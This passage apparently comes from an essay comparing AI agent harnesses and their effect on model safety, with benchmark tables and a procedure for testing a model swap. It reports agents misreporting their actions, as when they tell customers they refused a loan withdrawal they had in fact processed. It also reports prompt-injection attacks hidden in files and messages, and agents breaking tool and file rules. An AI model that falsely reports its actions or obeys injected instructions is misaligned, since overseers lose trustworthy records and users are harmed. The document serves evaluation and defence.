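| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |

GLM-5.3 was the second safest of 11 models in Mini-SWE-agent but the seventh safest of nine in Codex. Its safety scores in the two harnesses differ by 48.6 points, which is about 11 times the standard error if we treat the tasks as independent samples. The model solved 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both harnesses, so a lack of capability doesn't explain the difference.

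Feng and colleagues suspect that the harness's instructions affect the harm rate. Codex's system prompt includes the instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have nothing similar. Codex had the highest harm rate for five of the nine models that ran in it. But for all of those five except GLM-5.3, the lead over the next harness was only 2 to 4 points, so the instruction can't have the same effect on every model. Running GLM-5.3 in Codex without that instruction would be an easy way to test its effect.

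*SABER* likely found such stable results for two reasons. First, most of its models did harm in more than 70% of the runs that counted, which leaves little room for a harness to make things worse. Feng and colleagues also found that harnesses matter more for stronger models. Second, the harnesses in *SABER* may have been more alike. For ten of the 11 models, the V³AST-Bench results differ by at most 8.1 points between Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, the two light harnesses.

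Personal-assistant harnesses also show large differences. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested each model-harness pair three times on each of 128 workflows with malicious instructions hidden in their files and messages. The attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two. For the four models that ran in all three harnesses, the choice of model accounts for about two thirds of the variation in attack success, and the harness and the interaction between the two account for about a sixth each.

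Noticing an attack didn't reliably prevent it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded. A company that tested only whether the model recognized risks would have overestimated how well the agent resisted attacks.

A model isn't necessarily safer in its native harness. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in OpenClaw and in their developers' own harnesses on tasks with rules about tools, files and confidential information. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

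| Model | Rule-following, OpenClaw | Rule-following, native | Completion, OpenClaw | Completion, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

All three models got more done in their native harnesses, but GPT-5.4 went from the best of the three at following rules to the worst. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* attributes this to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex, which gave it more chances to break a rule. In V³AST-Bench, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also had their highest harm rates in Codex, though the difference of 2 to 3 points could be chance.

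The differences were smaller in Huyut's bank, where the risks were milder. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. One Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, which put it last among the four, to 93.6% with the reviewer, which put it first. One DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points. Huyut's planned test of whether the harness affects the models differently was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

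A safety evaluation in one harness is therefore a reasonable first filter for choosing among models, but it poorly predicts how much harm a particular model will do in another harness. The V³AST-Bench results suggest that these predictions get worse as models get stronger.

### Controls that don't depend on the model's reading

The best reply to the argument about written modules is that permission checks, sandboxes and logs work whether or not the model follows instructions, so they still work when the model is swapped. If the harness refuses any refund above €50, the edit test on that limit will give the right result with every model. A few lines of code would also handle Huyut's 14-day window, including the date arithmetic that both the agent and the reviewer got wrong.

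However, such controls have to actually restrict the program. In one of Feng and colleagues' tasks, an agent treated a program as suspicious and tested it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The program still wrote ten junk files into the real workspace, because naming the folder a sandbox didn't limit where the program could write. In another run, the agent changed the root of the file system that the program could see, and the junk files stayed under the new root. The harness could enforce that restriction every time.

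The published safety scores are weak evidence of how well the harnesses' own protections work, because Feng and colleagues switched off permission checks in Claude Code, and approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so that agents could run without a human. Stricter settings would probably have prevented some of the harm and left more tasks unfinished.

Permissions also can't catch every misuse of a tool the agent needs, and they don't constrain an agent that can edit them. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, agents mostly chose reasonable tools but applied them to off-limits files or records. In *HarnessRisk*, the most successful attacks in all three harnesses came during setup, when the agent had legitimate authority to change security settings.

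Logs matter because an agent's account of its actions can be false. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes in which Huyut's agents broke a rule, the agent sent the customer a message denying what it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a late loan withdrawal and then told the customer that it couldn't, so anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Two language models judged which messages were denials, and the scripted customer's reply assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of them.

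A second reply, to the worry that swapping is hard, is that harnesses now share standards. *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*, a 2026 newsletter article, counts more than thirty coding harnesses released in the first half of that year and describes three standards they converged on: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting tools, a file called SKILL.md for project instructions, and a common interface for calling models. An easy swap can save a lot of money. The article lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, at $2.95, with nearly equal scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

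These standards don't cover everything the model depends on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models return part of their reasoning in a form that only their developer can read, and the harness has to send it back at the next step. Feng and colleagues didn't run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each harness drops the other family's reasoning and a translator can't restore it. An agent would still run without this reasoning, so a builder might attribute its lower score to the model.

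Training could also restore some of the lost control. For example, half of the training runs could forbid interface changes and half could require them, with the reward depending on whether the model complies. A model that ignored the goal field would then earn less reward, just as a model that always uses one editing format does when training mixes harnesses. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend training models to follow whatever plan they receive rather than one fixed workflow. The multi-harness experiments described earlier suggest that this kind of variety can work, but they measured task success, not conduct.

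### A procedure for swapping the model

Someone who wants to replace a model should test the old and new models in both the current harness and a candidate harness, such as the new model's native one. A neutral harness is also worth testing. On a Terminal-Bench leaderboard reproduced in *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in its native harness, Claude Code, which was 4.9 points lower than in the neutral Terminus-2.

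In this invented example, each cell gives the success rate, the cost per task and the share of runs that broke a rule.

| | Current harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60%, $1.00, 4% | 61%, $1.30, 4% |
| New model | 62%, $0.80, 9% | 72%, $1.10, 4% |

A builder who tested only the new model in the current harness would see a cheaper agent that solves slightly more tasks, and might miss that it breaks rules more than twice as often. A builder who tested only the two complete packages would see a 12-point gain but couldn't tell where it came from. Testing all four combinations of model and harness shows that the gain depends on the pairing, since the new model adds 11 points in the new harness but only 2 in the current one.

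The test itself has five steps:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Gorinova and colleagues want every benchmark entry to state the model, the harness version, the environment and the version of the dataset. They also warn that the setting for how long a model reasons can change the results. Use tasks from your own work where possible, with harmless twins for the risky ones.
2. **Check the connection.** Count rejected tool calls, look for clicks in the wrong place, and confirm that the harness returns the model's reasoning. Fix these faults before comparing scores.
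3. **Run every cell at least three times.** With 200 runs per cell, the 9-point difference between the two gains above has a standard error of about 7 points, if we treat the runs as independent. With 600 it is about 4.
4. **Compare case by case.** *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on the same 570 cases in Qwen Code and in Inspect, a general evaluation harness. The totals differed by only 16 cases, but the harnesses disagreed on 134, or 23.5%. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, so compare it with how often two runs of the same pair disagree.
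5. **Score conduct from the action log and repeat the edit tests.** Change a goal, a plan step and a stored memory in each cell, with a placebo edit for each, and check that the new model responds at least as reliably as the old one. Then try some forbidden actions to confirm that the harness blocks them.

Rare violations take the most test runs to detect. If an agent never breaks a rule in *n* independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper limit), so 300 clean runs only rule out rates above roughly 1%. For an action that must never happen, such as paying out a customer's savings to a stranger, no practical number of test runs is enough evidence of safety, so the harness has to block it.
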